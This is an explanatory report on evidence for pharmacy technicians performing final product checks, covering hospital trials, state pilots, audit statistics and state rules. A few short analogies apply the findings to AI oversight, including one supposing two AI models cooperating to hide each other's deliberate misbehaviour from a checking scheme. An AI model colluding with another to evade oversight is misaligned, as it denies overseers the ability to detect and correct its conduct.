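The result is weaker evidence about skill, because the pharmacists and technicians again checked in successive phases. Equally skilled checkers would have produced exactly this gap if the cassettes had contained 4.4 times as many errors per dose in the pharmacists' phase as in the technicians'. James and colleagues class the trial as a simulation, in which researchers plant errors. Three of the 41 people who trained as technician checkers were pharmacy interns, who are training to be pharmacists.

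### What later work adds

According to Pharmacy Times, a 2011 review by Adams, Martin and Stolpe covered 11 studies published since 1978 and found that technicians' accuracy in final checks was comparable to pharmacists'. Wilson had reached much the same conclusion from ten studies about a decade earlier. The two reviews probably share many of their studies, so they shouldn't count as independent findings.

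Adams also had a stake in the result. A 2012 article on team-based care by Adams and Stolpe lists Adams as a director at the National Association of Chain Drug Stores, whose members could save money by having technicians do more. Many of the people who ran the trials also wanted technicians to do more. These interests are a reason to give more weight to designs that leave little room for an auditor's judgment, though they don't make the counts wrong.

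*Interventions to decrease the incidence of dispensing errors in hospital pharmacy* (Poole, Kwong and colleagues, 2021) combined 11 studies of ways to reduce errors. The pooled error rate fell from 0.080% to 0.043%. But the interventions included dispensing machines and measures to prevent mix-ups between look-alike medicines as well as checks by accredited technicians, so the figure doesn't show how much the technicians contributed. The pooled rate also includes some errors that staff caught before dispensing, and a fall in those could mean that fillers made fewer mistakes or that checkers found fewer of them.

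Abbasi and Franz ran a more recent trial, on sterile intravenous preparations. A pharmacist rechecked all 4,000 doses in each phase, after a first check by another pharmacist in the first phase and by a technician with technological help in the second. Accuracy was 99.600% for pharmacists (16 errors) and 99.575% for technicians (17 errors). The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.26 percentage points in the technicians' favour to 0.31 against them. At the upper end of that interval, the technicians' true error rate could have been nearly 1.8 times the pharmacists' rate of 0.4%.

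| Trial | Errors left by pharmacists | Errors left by technicians | Technicians' rate ÷ pharmacists' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker, Johnson and Longe, 1978 | 45 in 2,420 | 21 in 2,403 | 0.47 |
| Klammer and Ensom, unit dose | 20 in 1,960 | 6 in 2,376 | 0.25 |
| Klammer and Ensom, intravenous | 2 in 2,617 | 3 in 2,560 | 1.5 |
| Washington State | 107 in 49,718 | 50 in 55,470 | 0.42 |
| Paluck and colleagues | 23 in 154,132 | 10 in 54,460 | 1.2 |
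| Minnesota dialysis syringes | 14 in 10,608 | 17 in 10,608 | 1.2 |
| Ambrose and colleagues | 172 in 35,829 | 178 in 161,740 | 0.23 |
| Abbasi and Franz | 16 in 4,000 | 17 in 4,000 | 1.1 |

The pharmacists' residual error rates range from 0.015% at Riverview to 1.86% in the 1978 trial, a factor of about 125. Pharmacists surely don't differ that much in skill. The trials counted different things and had different auditors and fillers, so an average accuracy across them means very little. It is safer to compare the ratio between technicians' and pharmacists' error rates within each trial.

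Technicians left at most half as many errors as pharmacists in four trials of unit-dose medicines, at least three of which used successive phases. They left about as many as pharmacists at Riverview, where both groups worked over the same months, and in the Minnesota dialysis program, where both checked the same syringes. This suggests that using successive phases exaggerated the technicians' advantage. But successive phases can't be the whole explanation, because technicians had no advantage in the two intravenous trials, which also used them.

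### Why technicians did as well or better

Hospitals may have chosen unusually careful technicians. In Klammer and Ensom's survey of their own department, 31% of the technicians who replied would not have been comfortable with a technician making the final check of oral refills, so those who volunteered were probably among the more confident. The pharmacists they were compared with were those who normally did the checking. If selection mattered, it happened before the training began, because certification seems to have filtered out nobody. All seven candidates at Riverview passed, as did 39 of 41 in Los Angeles, where the other two had resigned or moved to different work before finishing.

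The training itself might also explain the technicians' better results, since they had just learned and practised the task while pharmacists relied on old habits. Riverview provides a weak test of this explanation. Its technicians had held their certificates for about 75 weeks on average, so any advantage from fresh training might well have faded, and they did no better than the pharmacists. The pharmacists averaged 13 years of work and the technicians eight, but Paluck and colleagues found no significant link between experience and accuracy, though with only 12 checkers they could have missed one.

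Pharmacists may also have been more distracted than technicians, because they have other work to do while on duty. James and colleagues report that workload, interruptions and distractions increase dispensing errors. Some pharmacists may also have resented having to check. In Drug Topics' *California accepts 'tech-check-tech' in hospitals*, Ambrose recalls that pharmacists felt frustrated when the state made them check cassettes.

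Staff at St. Paul's pointed out that a pharmacist checking a refill sometimes also reviews whether the medicine is appropriate. This divides the pharmacist's attention but may also protect patients. Every trial in the table counted only product errors, so a pharmacist who noticed a dangerous order but missed a labeling error would have scored worse than a technician who did the reverse. Klammer and Ensom replied that ward pharmacists already reviewed patients' records every day. In a hospital without that separate review, delegating the check could cause harm that these trials would not have recorded.

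Both groups at St. Paul's knew they were being assessed, but the technicians had more to prove. Ensom and Tierney (2004), in *Expanded Technician Roles versus Patient Safety*, argue that technician checkers also face closer scrutiny than pharmacists outside the trials. Their hospitals certified technician checkers, audited them, and made them recertify if their quality slipped. They doubted that departments where pharmacists did the final check had similar controls. If they are right, the trials compared audited technicians with pharmacists whom nobody normally audited, and the audits partly explain the technicians' good results.

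This makes the results more useful to a hospital, which can keep auditing indefinitely. By analogy, the results support delegating AI oversight only where experts can train the checker and keep sampling the work.

Checking by technicians can have good average results and still allow rare disasters. Ensom and Tierney wrote after errors had what they call "catastrophic results" at a Calgary hospital pharmacy where technicians checked other technicians' work. They still supported the practice, and wanted hospitals to look at labelling, product design and work processes instead of returning the check to pharmacists. A trial of a few thousand doses can't settle whether pharmacists should take back the check, because it is unlikely to include even one such error.

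Technicians may still be as good as pharmacists at this task, or better. James, Davies and Kinchin (2010), in *Understanding vs. competency*, found that student and staff pharmacists could both detect dispensing errors although neither group had more than a superficial understanding of the dispensing process. That fits the idea that product verification needs little theory. So does a simulation at a teaching hospital in which pharmacists missed 100 of 812 planted errors and nurses missed 145. Nurses have more clinical education than technicians, but they don't routinely fill drawers. Familiarity with the packages, which technicians handle constantly, may matter more than general knowledge of medicine.

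Most likely, trained technicians and pharmacists are about equally good at spotting a wrong package, and training, audits and having only one task gave the technicians an advantage in some of the trials. The syringe comparison is the best evidence for equal ability, because nothing about the packages could favour either group. Matching pharmacists is a modest standard, however, because if pharmacists miss 15% to 20% of errors in ordinary work, technicians who match them miss just as many.

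### Trials that could separate the explanations

A better trial would give technicians and pharmacists the same cassettes to check, as the Minnesota program did with syringes. Researchers would restore every cassette between checks, randomize which group checked first, and keep the auditor from knowing who had checked each one. Differences in filling and auditing would then affect both groups equally.

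Researchers could measure how much the course matters by randomly assigning half the pharmacists and half the technicians to take it. If trained pharmacists caught up with trained technicians, training would explain the gap. Testing everyone again a year later would show whether the benefit lasts. Choosing technicians at random from the whole department, instead of asking for volunteers, would avoid selection bias. Such experiments are practical. Paluck and colleagues cite a 1983 trial by McGhan, Smith and Adams that randomized pharmacists and technicians in outpatient dispensing, although it compared their dispensing rather than their checking.

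To test whether attention explains the difference, researchers could have pharmacists check some cassettes during a normal shift and others in a quiet room with no phone and no clinical duties. If the pharmacists' detection rate rose in the quiet room to match the technicians', a hospital might gain as much by protecting pharmacists from interruptions as by replacing them with technicians. To measure the effect of being watched, researchers could plant errors without warning in some weeks and announce the test in others. If a technician's detection rate fell sharply in the unannounced weeks, being watched would account for part of that technician's trial result.

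Researchers don't need enormous samples for any of this if they plant the errors. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an 85% detection rate from a 93% one, they need to show each group about 240 planted errors. The number of checkers matters just as much. Showing ten errors to each of 24 technicians would provide some evidence about technicians in general, whereas showing all 240 to one technician would repeat the weakness of the Vancouver trial.

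## Pilot programs in community pharmacies

In a hospital, a nurse may notice a wrong tablet that a technician has missed. Community pharmacies lack that safeguard, and until 2014 most research on technician checking came from hospitals. *Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice* (Andreski, Martin et al., 2020) describes Iowa's 2014–2015 pilot as the first statewide test of the practice in American community pharmacies. Wisconsin and Tennessee followed. On average, trained technicians in these pilots missed about as many errors as pharmacists did, or fewer. The results are less reassuring about rare, dangerous errors and about the occasional pharmacy where delegation goes badly.

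### Iowa's seven pharmacies

The Iowa Pharmacy Association's *A Pharmacy Pilot or Demonstration Research Project for a New Practice Model* (2016) is the final report on the pilot's first phase. It covers 18 months at seven independent and small-chain pharmacies. To get a baseline, each pharmacy rechecked between 750 and 926 refills that a pharmacist had passed. Starting in June 2014, trained technicians made the final check on refills, and each pharmacy was supposed to recheck 50 of those refills a month. Refills are easier to check than new prescriptions because a pharmacist has already reviewed the order at least once.

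Pharmacists left 15 errors in 5,565 refills (0.27%) and technicians left 33 in 5,950 (0.55%). The association classed two of the pharmacists' errors and four of the technicians' as threats to patient safety. Those counts are so small that the technicians' true rate of such errors could be anywhere from a quarter to 20 times the pharmacists' rate.

Nineteen of the technicians' 33 errors involved safety caps, the child-resistant lids on medicine bottles. The association counted these as administrative errors, along with wrong quantities, although the wrong cap could let a toddler open the bottle.

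The report also gives results for each pharmacy, identified only by letter:

| Pharmacy | Errors left by pharmacists | Errors left by technicians | Change in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 752 | 0 in 875 | −0.13 |
| B | 3 in 758 | 4 in 800 | +0.10 |
| C | 1 in 752 | 6 in 837 | +0.58 |
| D | 4 in 750 | 0 in 850 | −0.53 |
| E | 1 in 773 | 22 in 836 | +2.50 |
| F | 5 in 854 | 1 in 850 | −0.47 |
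| G | 0 in 926 | 0 in 850 | 0 |

The technicians' refills in the table add up to 5,898 instead of 5,950, a discrepancy too small to matter. Two-thirds of the technicians' errors happened at Pharmacy E, which matters much more.

### Two p-values from the same errors

The association found no significant difference between technicians and pharmacists (p = 0.484). But pooling the refills from all seven pharmacies gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would normally count as evidence that the technicians did worse. The two calculations use different units of observation.

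The pooled test treats every refill as an independent observation, but errors in the same pharmacy often share a cause, which statisticians call clustering. If one technician misunderstands which patients should get an easy-open cap and this leads to ten errors, the pooled test counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence about technicians in general.

The technicians' errors in Iowa were heavily clustered by pharmacy. If the errors had been independent, the seven pharmacies' counts would have had a variance of about 4.7, equal to their average. The actual variance was 64, more than 13 times as large, so the technicians' 5,900 refills provide roughly as much information as 440 independent ones. The pharmacists' counts varied only a little more than chance would predict, so delegation made the differences between pharmacies much larger in this pilot.

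The association avoided this problem by treating each pharmacy as one observation. A paired t-test on the seven changes in the table, which compares their average with how widely they vary, reproduces the association's p-value of 0.484. But with only seven observations that vary this much, the test would have found a significant difference only if the technicians' error rate had been more than four times the pharmacists'. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.67 percentage points in the technicians' favour to 1.26 points against them, so the pilot would fail a non-inferiority test with any sensible margin.

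A test like this can detect a modest harm spread across most pharmacies, but it also cannot detect a large harm in only one of them, because one very bad result raises the variation between pharmacies as fast as it raises the average change. If the results at the other six pharmacies had stayed the same, the p-value could not have fallen below about 0.35, no matter how many errors technicians left at pharmacy E.

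The association called pharmacy E an outlier that had struggled to adopt the new arrangement. It calculated that without pharmacy E, the technicians' error rate was 0.22%, compared with 0.27% for pharmacists. But the pharmacists' figure still includes pharmacy E's baseline. Excluding that too raises the pharmacists' rate to 0.29%, which slightly widens the gap in the technicians' favor.

Leaving out pharmacy E is reasonable when estimating how a typical pharmacy would do, but much less so when deciding whether to allow the practice across a state, because some pharmacies in the state will struggle too. Pharmacists at pharmacy E had left one error in 773 refills, so the trouble appeared only after technicians took over the checking. Three of the technicians' four patient-safety errors also happened there.

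The trouble at pharmacy E seems to have lasted more than six months, although the association wrote that it was resolved within that time. By the association's own count, technicians at all seven pharmacies together left only 16 errors between June and November 2014, so at least six of pharmacy E's 22 errors came later.

The Iowa Pharmacy Association's last quarterly report on the pilot lists no errors in 1,217 technician-checked refills audited from August to November 2015. At the pharmacists' baseline error rate, the chance of finding no errors in that many refills would be about 4%. But one of the seven pharmacies had closed by then, and pharmacy E's records stop in June. The result therefore shows that technicians can do well with practice in pharmacies that adapted to the change, but it provides no evidence that pharmacy E recovered.

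Andreski, Myers, Gainer and Pudlo published the same pilot in a journal in 2018, with slightly different figures that don't change the conclusion. Andreski and colleagues later quoted the 2018 overall error rates as 0.27% for pharmacists and 0.51% for technicians (p = 0.513), and the patient-safety error rates as 0.053% for pharmacists and 0.065% for technicians.

By analogy, clustering could be even worse when an AI model does the checking. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a million checks by that model may be closer to one independent observation than to a million.

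### Ten more pharmacies, and the opposite result

Iowa's second phase began in February 2015 at ten other pharmacies, including branches of Walgreens, Target and the supermarket chain Hy-Vee. According to the Iowa Pharmacy Association, by the end of October pharmacists had missed 50 errors in the 7,884 refills they checked (0.63%), and technicians had missed 18 in 6,979 (0.26%). Pooling these refills gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference, which this time favours the technicians.

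In the pooled tests, technicians did worse than pharmacists in the first seven pharmacies and better in the next ten. A few unusual pharmacies are much more likely to have produced both results than real differences between technicians and pharmacists. When the association treated each pharmacy as one observation, it again found no significant difference (p = 0.696).

Across all 17 pharmacies, pharmacists left 65 errors in 13,449 refills (0.48%) and technicians left 51 in 12,929 (0.39%). This is decent evidence that technicians are about as accurate overall, but the kinds of error differ. Pharmacists left one wrong drug and no wrong strengths, while technicians left three of each. If the two groups were equally good at catching these errors, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen about one time in eight, even before allowing for clustering.

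This evidence is limited, because half of the technicians' six errors happened at pharmacy E, and the second phase's categories add up to 12 technician errors instead of the reported 18. Still, wrong-drug and wrong-strength errors are the errors most likely to kill someone, and the total error rate barely reflects them because it is made up mostly of errors in caps, quantities and paperwork.

### Wisconsin's much larger difference

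Wisconsin's pilot covered new prescriptions as well as refills, and its results were far more favourable to technicians. During 2017, auditors found errors in 0.16% of the 12,891 prescriptions that pharmacists had verified and 0.01% of the 27,447 that technicians had verified. This means pharmacists missed 20 or 21 errors and technicians missed between two and four. When each pharmacy was counted as one observation, the average error rates were 0.19% for pharmacists and 0.03% for technicians (p = 0.020), so a single bad pharmacy can't explain the difference.

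Better checking by technicians can't plausibly explain all of it either. If pharmacists caught 85% of errors, as they seem to have done in the Washington State hospitals, technicians would have needed to catch more than 98% to leave so few, which is higher than technicians' average in tests with planted errors.

The study compared the same pharmacies before and after the change, with no control group, so its results could have other explanations. For the baseline, each pharmacy had another pharmacist, a pharmacy intern or a technician trained in checking recheck at least 50 prescriptions a day for 15 days. Once technicians took over checking, only pharmacists could audit, and they rechecked at least 5% of each technician's prescriptions every day.

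Someone who rechecks prescriptions for three weeks as part of a special exercise probably stays alert, but a pharmacist who does it every day for months, and finds an error once in about 9,000 prescriptions, may stop looking closely. Experiments on searching for rare targets suggest this happens. If auditors missed more errors in the second period, the technicians would have looked better than they were.

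The prescriptions may have differed too. Technicians could not verify medicines that the pharmacy had compounded (mixed on site) or reconstituted from powder, or that it would mail or deliver. They also had to leave a prescription to a pharmacist if it triggered a computer override, for instance because the drug code had changed. Andreski and colleagues describe no such exclusions for the baseline. If the pharmacists' sample included these prescriptions, it contained some of the cases where mistakes are most likely.

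Each technician had to qualify by verifying 1,000 prescriptions with at least 99.8% accuracy, which allows two errors. At the pharmacists' baseline error rate, about one pharmacist in five would have failed. But, as with other accuracy standards, the test was easier when the people filling the prescriptions made fewer errors. A technician who approved every prescription without checking it would pass about one time in eight if they made errors in 0.5% of prescriptions, and about two times in three if they made errors in 0.2%.

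The requirement was also slow to meet. Technicians couldn't verify prescriptions they had filled, so qualifying one required a second technician to fill the prescriptions and a pharmacist to recheck all 1,000. In small pharmacies this took weeks or months, and Andreski and colleagues recommended finding quicker methods. The permanent rules, as published by the Wisconsin Legislature, require only 500 verifications at the same accuracy. This saves time, but if 0.5% of prescriptions are filled incorrectly, it more than doubles the chance that a technician who approves every prescription without checking it will pass.

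The pharmacies weren't typical, because the organizers chose ones with an exemplary record of patient care, and many learned of the pilot through a network of accredited, high-quality pharmacies. Of the 16 that joined, one withdrew because of staff turnover and two because new software didn't suit technician checking. All the error data were self-reported, and Andreski and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have been inclined to report what looked good.

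The funders also wanted technicians to do more. The Pharmacy Society of Wisconsin, where two of the four authors worked, paid for the study with the National Association of Chain Drug Stores.

The safest conclusion is that technicians in these well-run pharmacies missed very few errors that a pharmacist's audit could find. The pilot doesn't show that they were at least ten times as accurate as pharmacists.

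### Other pilots

*Evaluation of community pharmacy tech-check-tech as a strategy for practice advancement* (Fleagle Miller, Cesarz and Rough, 2018) describes a smaller study that the University of Wisconsin's health system ran at a pharmacy that served outpatients and mailed prescriptions. Technicians were 99.95% accurate and pharmacists 99.74%, so the pharmacists' error rate was about five times as high. The researchers measured each group for four weeks but used different methods. For technicians, they counted the wrong prescriptions that a pharmacist found in a second check. For pharmacists, they used direct observation.

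An observer whose only job is to watch may notice errors that a pharmacist doing a routine check would miss. But this could explain the whole difference only if the pharmacists who rechecked the technicians' work missed four out of five errors while the observer missed none. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the technicians at this one pharmacy were at least as good at checking as the pharmacists.

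*The Optimizing Care Model* (Hohmeier, Garst and colleagues, 2019) compared three months before technician checking began with three months after at 14 Tennessee pharmacies. The rate of errors that the final check missed fell from 0.085% to 0.063% (p < 0.001). If that p-value comes from pooled prescriptions, each period must have included at least 330,000 prescriptions, about as many as 14 busy pharmacies might dispense in three months. Nobody could have audited that many, so the count would consist largely of errors that staff or patients happened to notice. Here too, the pharmacies reported their own data.

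Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because staff may become more careful during a pilot. Patti Napier, a community pharmacist who evaluated a New Zealand pilot for a doctorate, wanted to measure how many errors the checkers caught but could not. The University of Otago (2017) reports that technicians found the same types of error as pharmacists, and possibly more. Several pharmacists told Napier there were fewer errors to find because everyone had become "a lot more focused on not making mistakes". If fillers in Wisconsin and Tennessee also became more careful, that alone would have lowered the residual error rate.

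Iowa then tested technician checking of new prescriptions. The National Association of Chain Drug Stores (NACDS) says that the findings were similar but that the researchers had not yet published them. This adds little evidence, because NACDS gives no numbers and funds such pilots. New prescriptions should be tested separately because a patient who has never taken the medicine has no earlier bottle to compare with the new one, whereas a patient whose refill contains tablets of a different colour may ask why.

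### What pharmacists did with the time

Delegating checks to technicians is meant to free pharmacists' time. In every pilot that measured how pharmacists used their time, they spent a much larger share of it on patient care after the change.

| Pilot | Time on patient care, before → after | Time on dispensing, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa, first phase | 15.9% → 35.1% | 67.3% → 48.6% |
| Iowa, second phase | 16.4% → 32.8% | 74.2% → 54.6% |
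| Wisconsin, one pharmacy | 25.9% → 58.6% | 61.7% → 13.7% |
| Tennessee | 25% → 43% | 63% → 37% |
| New Zealand | 29% → 58% | Not given |

The reported effects all point in the same direction, but their sizes are uncertain. Pharmacists in Iowa, Wisconsin and Tennessee recorded their own time, knowing what the pilots were meant to achieve. Wisconsin's figures come from the only pharmacy that kept full records, since pharmacists at the others found logging their time disruptive. The 2018 journal paper on Iowa's first phase gives the baseline for patient care as 20% instead of 15.9%, which reduces the gain by about a fifth. At the University of Wisconsin's pharmacy, where observers timed the checks, the projected saving was smaller, at 23 days of a pharmacist's time a year.

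More time on patient care doesn't always lead to more services. In Iowa's first phase, the average number of services per pharmacist hour rose from 2.9 to 5.2. At pharmacy G, however, the share of time spent on patient care nearly tripled while services fell from 11.8 an hour to 10.1. Pharmacists there may have spent longer with each patient, as pharmacists in the pilot often said they did, or they may have classified the same work differently. Paid services rose from 0.11 to 0.35 an hour, but the increase was not statistically significant. A pharmacy that can't charge for the extra care has less reason to keep providing it.

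Delegation also required extra staff. Six of Iowa's first seven pharmacies added a clerk or more technician help at some point, and many needed one part-time person for 10 to 20 hours a week. At 2025 median pay, that costs the same as three to six and a half hours of a pharmacist's time. Pharmacists spent less time dispensing, which freed about seven and a half hours a week for each full-time pharmacist. In a pharmacy with one full-time pharmacist, the freed time would therefore be worth more than the added staff cost, but only by about an hour of pharmacist pay a week if it needed 20 extra hours. Some of the freed time may also have come from the added staff taking over other dispensing work, rather than from delegating checks.

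A year after the change, technicians in Iowa tended to report more stress and less satisfaction with their choice of career, while pharmacists tended to be more satisfied with theirs. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the survey covered staff at only seven pharmacies and could easily have missed a real effect. The Iowa Pharmacy Association attributed the stress to the technicians' added responsibility and suggested giving some of their other tasks to support staff. NACDS nevertheless says the new roles are good for both groups' job satisfaction, citing 14 interviews with people involved in the three states' pilots.

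The stress matters for accuracy as well as for the technicians. If technicians outperformed pharmacists in the hospital trials partly because checking was their only task, a technician who checks packages between answering calls and serving customers may lose that advantage.

### After the pilots

Technician checking is now permanent in both Iowa and Wisconsin, but there seem to be no published accuracy figures from the permanent programs. The data probably exist, because the Iowa Administrative Code's *TPV program quality assurance* (2025) required a pharmacist to recheck a representative sample of each checking technician's work every quarter and the pharmacy to keep the records. If 100 pharmacies each rechecked 50 prescriptions a month and published the results, those results would cover 60,000 prescriptions a year, more than twice as many as the audits of Wisconsin's technicians covered.

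Such figures also lack a good baseline. In a 2024 policy statement, the American Public Health Association (APHA) wrote that little research has examined dispensing in outpatient pharmacies, and that the types and frequency of errors there are not well understood.

Permanent programs may do worse than the pilots because they get less help. During Iowa's first phase, a project manager visited each pharmacy every two or three months, and two pharmacies needed formal plans to fix their problems. The Iowa Pharmacy Association considered this much support unsustainable. In 2016 it proposed a further phase in which pharmacies would rely on templates and instructions and run their own audits. Pharmacists would still recheck 50 refills a month. If they found more errors than expected, the pharmacy would retrain its technicians and then, for a day to a week, recheck everything they approved.

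An audit of that size can detect a pharmacy with a high error rate. At pharmacy E's rate of 2.6%, a sample of 50 refills would contain no errors about one month in four, but three months in a row without errors would be very unlikely. The audit can't reliably detect a smaller decline in accuracy. If the error rate doubled from 0.27% to 0.54%, a year of audits would find about three errors on average instead of between one and two, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

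Pharmacies also don't delegate as often as the rules allow. The first seven Iowa pharmacies used technician checking 58% of the time, short of their 75% goal, which they attributed to a shortage of technicians. The second group reached 78% in its third quarter. In Wisconsin, a pharmacy that lost its only qualified technician had to return to pharmacist checking, and the experience requirements made a replacement hard to find. Andreski and colleagues recommended that each pharmacy qualify several technicians and rotate them.

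For *Scaling technician product verification* (2021), Saling, Atchley and colleagues interviewed, surveyed and observed staff at a large pharmacy chain that was introducing technician checking. Pharmacies similarly tended to go back to pharmacist checking "at the first sign of distress". Saling and colleagues concluded that technician checking has to be the normal procedure, with pharmacist checking as the exception. Otherwise pharmacists take the work back on the busiest days, when they have the least time for it.

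## What the rules require, and the dispute over allowing technicians to check

The organizers of the community pilots chose which pharmacies took part, and in Iowa a project manager kept visiting them. When a US state makes technician checking permanent, written rules have to replace much of this selection and follow-up. The legislature passes a statute, and the board of pharmacy, the state agency that licenses pharmacists, writes the details. Colorado, Iowa, Wisconsin, North Carolina and California all leave clinical review to pharmacists. They differ much more in how a technician qualifies to check, how many packages a pharmacist rechecks, and whether employers may cut pharmacists' hours.

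### Tasks that need no discretion

Legislators usually defend delegation by separating routine tasks from those that need a pharmacist's judgment. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1336* (2026) lets a supervising pharmacist delegate the final check of a product to a technician or intern. The pharmacist must ensure that the delegated tasks "do not require the exercise of discretion or clinical judgment".

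Other states word the test differently. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Standards—Practice of Pharmacy* (2025) lets pharmacists delegate "any nonclinical function" to a technician with suitable training. Rule text filed with the North Carolina Office of Administrative Hearings bars technicians from any act that requires a pharmacist's professional judgment. Deciding whether a smudged label is still readable enough to send out, for example, takes discretion but no clinical knowledge, so Iowa's wording permits a technician to do it and Colorado's, read literally, does not.

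Colorado's test also implies that a checker shouldn't resolve a mismatch alone. Suppose a barcode scanner rejects a bottle because its drug code differs from the code on the order. The bottle might hold the wrong drug, or the right drug from another manufacturer. The technician can notice the mismatch without using discretion but would need discretion to ignore it, and so should call the pharmacist.

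Colorado's definition also makes a pharmacist responsible for catching typing errors at order entry. The pharmacist must review the entered order for accuracy as well as suitability before the final check begins. The technician then verifies that the drug, strength and formulation taken from stock are correct. The definition doesn't mention quantities, labels or safety caps, although most errors in Iowa's pilots were of that kind. Pharmacies and the board have to decide who checks for them.

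### Safeguards compared

Colorado's board finalized its rules on October 1, 2026. According to NACDS's *Colorado* (2026), the rules let certified and trained technicians, as well as interns, verify products under a pharmacist's supervision. The table compares the Colorado act with Wisconsin's rule and two versions of Iowa's. The older Iowa version, the Iowa Administrative Code's *Technology-Assisted Technician Product Verification Programs* (2019), is detailed. A much shorter rule replaced it in 2025, and a 2018 statute also remains in force.

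| Safeguard | Colorado act, 2026 | Iowa, 2019–2025 | Iowa since 2025 | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical review by a pharmacist | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Checker's qualification | Left to the board | National certificate, 2,000 hours of experience, training | Training that the pharmacy designs | 500 hours of experience or an accredited program, training, 500 checks at 99.8% accuracy |
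| Excluded drugs | Controlled substances and any others the board lists | The pharmacy's own list | The pharmacy's own list | No drug excluded by name |
| Barcode warnings | Nothing specified | Only a pharmacist may override them | Technicians may not override them | Nothing specified |
| Audit by a pharmacist | Periodic checks, no fixed share | 1% or 25 packages a quarter, whichever is greater | No fixed share | At least 5% |
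| Individual tracking | Nothing specified | A separate audit of each checker | A record of who filled and who checked | An accuracy rate for each checker |
| After poor results | Nothing specified | Retraining after any error | Nothing specified | Requalification below 99.8% over 12 months |
| Pharmacists' hours | A plan to maintain and redirect them | On-site hours may not fall | The board may demand a plan | Nothing specified |

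Clinical review is the only safeguard required in all four columns, but an order that was safe when the pharmacist reviewed it may be wrong by the time a technician checks the package. North Carolina addresses this for doses that an automated system selects. A technician may check such a dose only if the order hasn't changed since the pharmacist's review, according to the North Carolina Board of Pharmacy's *Rule Amendment Creates Additional Pathways for Validating Technicians* (2026).

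The same board has also proposed relaxing the review itself. A pharmacist manager in a health care facility could set criteria that identify which patients can safely receive certain medicines. Staff could then dispense those medicines to patients who meet the criteria, without a separate review of each patient. A pharmacist would still make the clinical judgment, but only once for a whole class of patients, so one mistake in the criteria could affect them all.

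### Proving that a checker is good enough

Wisconsin tests whether a technician can check accurately, while North Carolina relies mainly on credentials. A North Carolina checker, called a "validating technician", needs national certification plus one of two further qualifications. The older one is an associate's degree in pharmacy technology, which usually takes two years. Since May 1, 2026, technicians have also been able to qualify with two certificates from the Pharmacy Technician Certification Board, an advanced one and one in product verification. The North Carolina Board of Pharmacy proposed the change, arguing that any technician can enter the certification programs but only some can attend a degree course.

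If a pharmacy's only checker leaves, it can hire someone who already holds a certificate. But a certificate doesn't show how well its holder checks when the pharmacy is busy. Wisconsin's test of 500 audited checks is a better measure of this because it uses real packages and is spread over at least five days, although it is easier to pass where prescriptions are filled carefully.

The Wisconsin Legislature's text requires practical training with simulated errors before that test. The training must include at least two wrong drugs, two wrong strengths and two wrong formulations, plus two omitted medicines if the pharmacy uses unit-dose packages. Six planted errors are useful practice but too few to measure accuracy well, because a technician who catches only 70% of errors would still find all six about 12% of the time.

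North Dakota's rule on *Technicians checking technicians* makes a simpler distinction. A trainee may fill a package, but the technician who verifies it must have finished training.

### Drugs and warnings that go back to the pharmacist

Colorado excludes controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people abuse them. The act doesn't include a reason, but theft is a likely one. Product verification catches accidental errors because the second technician wants to find the first one's mistakes, but two technicians who had agreed to steal tablets could approve each other's packages. Similarly, having one AI model check another's work guards against deliberate misbehavior only if the two won't cooperate to hide it.

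Wisconsin restricts the stock from which the filler takes the medicine, but excludes no class of drug by name. The stock must be in the manufacturer's original package, or a pharmacist must have ensured that its label gives the right name, strength, form and expiry date. Otherwise, a mislabelled stock bottle could mislead the filler and the checker in the same way.

Iowa's 2019 rule required the pharmacy's system to scan each stock container and compare its drug code with the order. Only a pharmacist could override a warning or, if the scanner broke, verify the product by eye. An accuracy figure from a pharmacy following this rule therefore measures the technician and scanner together.

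The replacement rule in the Iowa Administrative Code still requires barcode scanning and forbids technicians to override warnings, but it doesn't specify who should check when a scanner fails. A pharmacy could cover this in its own policies, but one that forgot to do so might not notice the gap until its scanner failed, when staff would be under pressure to keep the queue moving.

### What the audits can detect

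If a technician checks 24,000 packages a year, a pharmacist in Wisconsin must audit at least 1,200 of them. Iowa's old rule required only 240. If the auditor finds every remaining error, Wisconsin's 99.8% standard allows at most two errors in 1,200 packages.

Wisconsin's larger sample separates good checkers from poor ones much better than Iowa's did. A Wisconsin technician who leaves errors in 0.1% of packages would fall below the standard in about one yearly assessment in eight, while one who leaves errors in 0.5% would do so in 94% of them. Iowa's old rule required retraining after any error. Based on the audits alone, the better technician would have needed retraining in about one year in five, and the worse one in about seven years in ten.

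If only 0.2% of packages were wrong before the check, even a Wisconsin technician who approved every package without opening it would meet the standard more than half the time.

Wisconsin's standard is also harsher on technicians who check less. Someone who checks fewer than 10,000 packages a year may have fewer than 500 audited, so a single error pushes accuracy below 99.8%. The technician then has to repeat the 500 fully audited checks. The pharmacist who finds the error has a reason to overlook it, because they may have to audit those checks. Pharmacists can reduce the problem by auditing more than 5% of packages, so that one error lowers the accuracy rate by less.

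Tracking each technician separately matters because an average can hide one poor checker. Suppose four technicians check equal numbers of packages. Three leave errors in 0.05% of their packages and the fourth in 0.6%. Together they're about 99.81% accurate, so they would pass as a group even though the fourth leaves 12 times as many errors as each of the others.

Colorado's act requires pharmacies to record and evaluate potential errors as well as actual ones, including those that never reach a patient. This could produce better evidence than auditing any fixed share of checks, because a pharmacy could combine these records with an audit to estimate its checkers' detection rate. Wisconsin's required audit record, by contrast, contains only the errors that checkers missed. Its required categories of error also omit wrong quantities and expired medicines, although technicians learn about both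 in training.

### Iowa loosened its rules and Wisconsin kept them

Iowa dropped its fixed audit share, experience requirement and automatic retraining in 2025. According to the Iowa Board of Pharmacy's *Adopted and Filed*, the board rescinded and replaced every chapter of its old rules under the governor's Executive Order 10. The Iowa Pharmacy Association, which had run the pilots, supported the change, and nobody else commented. A legislative committee imposed a 70-day delay but lifted it on August 11, 2025, according to the Iowa Administrative Code's *Pharmacy Board* (2025).

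The board was replacing its entire rulebook, so the change isn't evidence that audits of checking technicians had proved unnecessary, and pharmacies may have continued them. Pharmacies must still have a quality assurance program, but its purpose is to ensure that they follow their own policies. A pharmacy with weak policies could comply and still learn little about its checkers.

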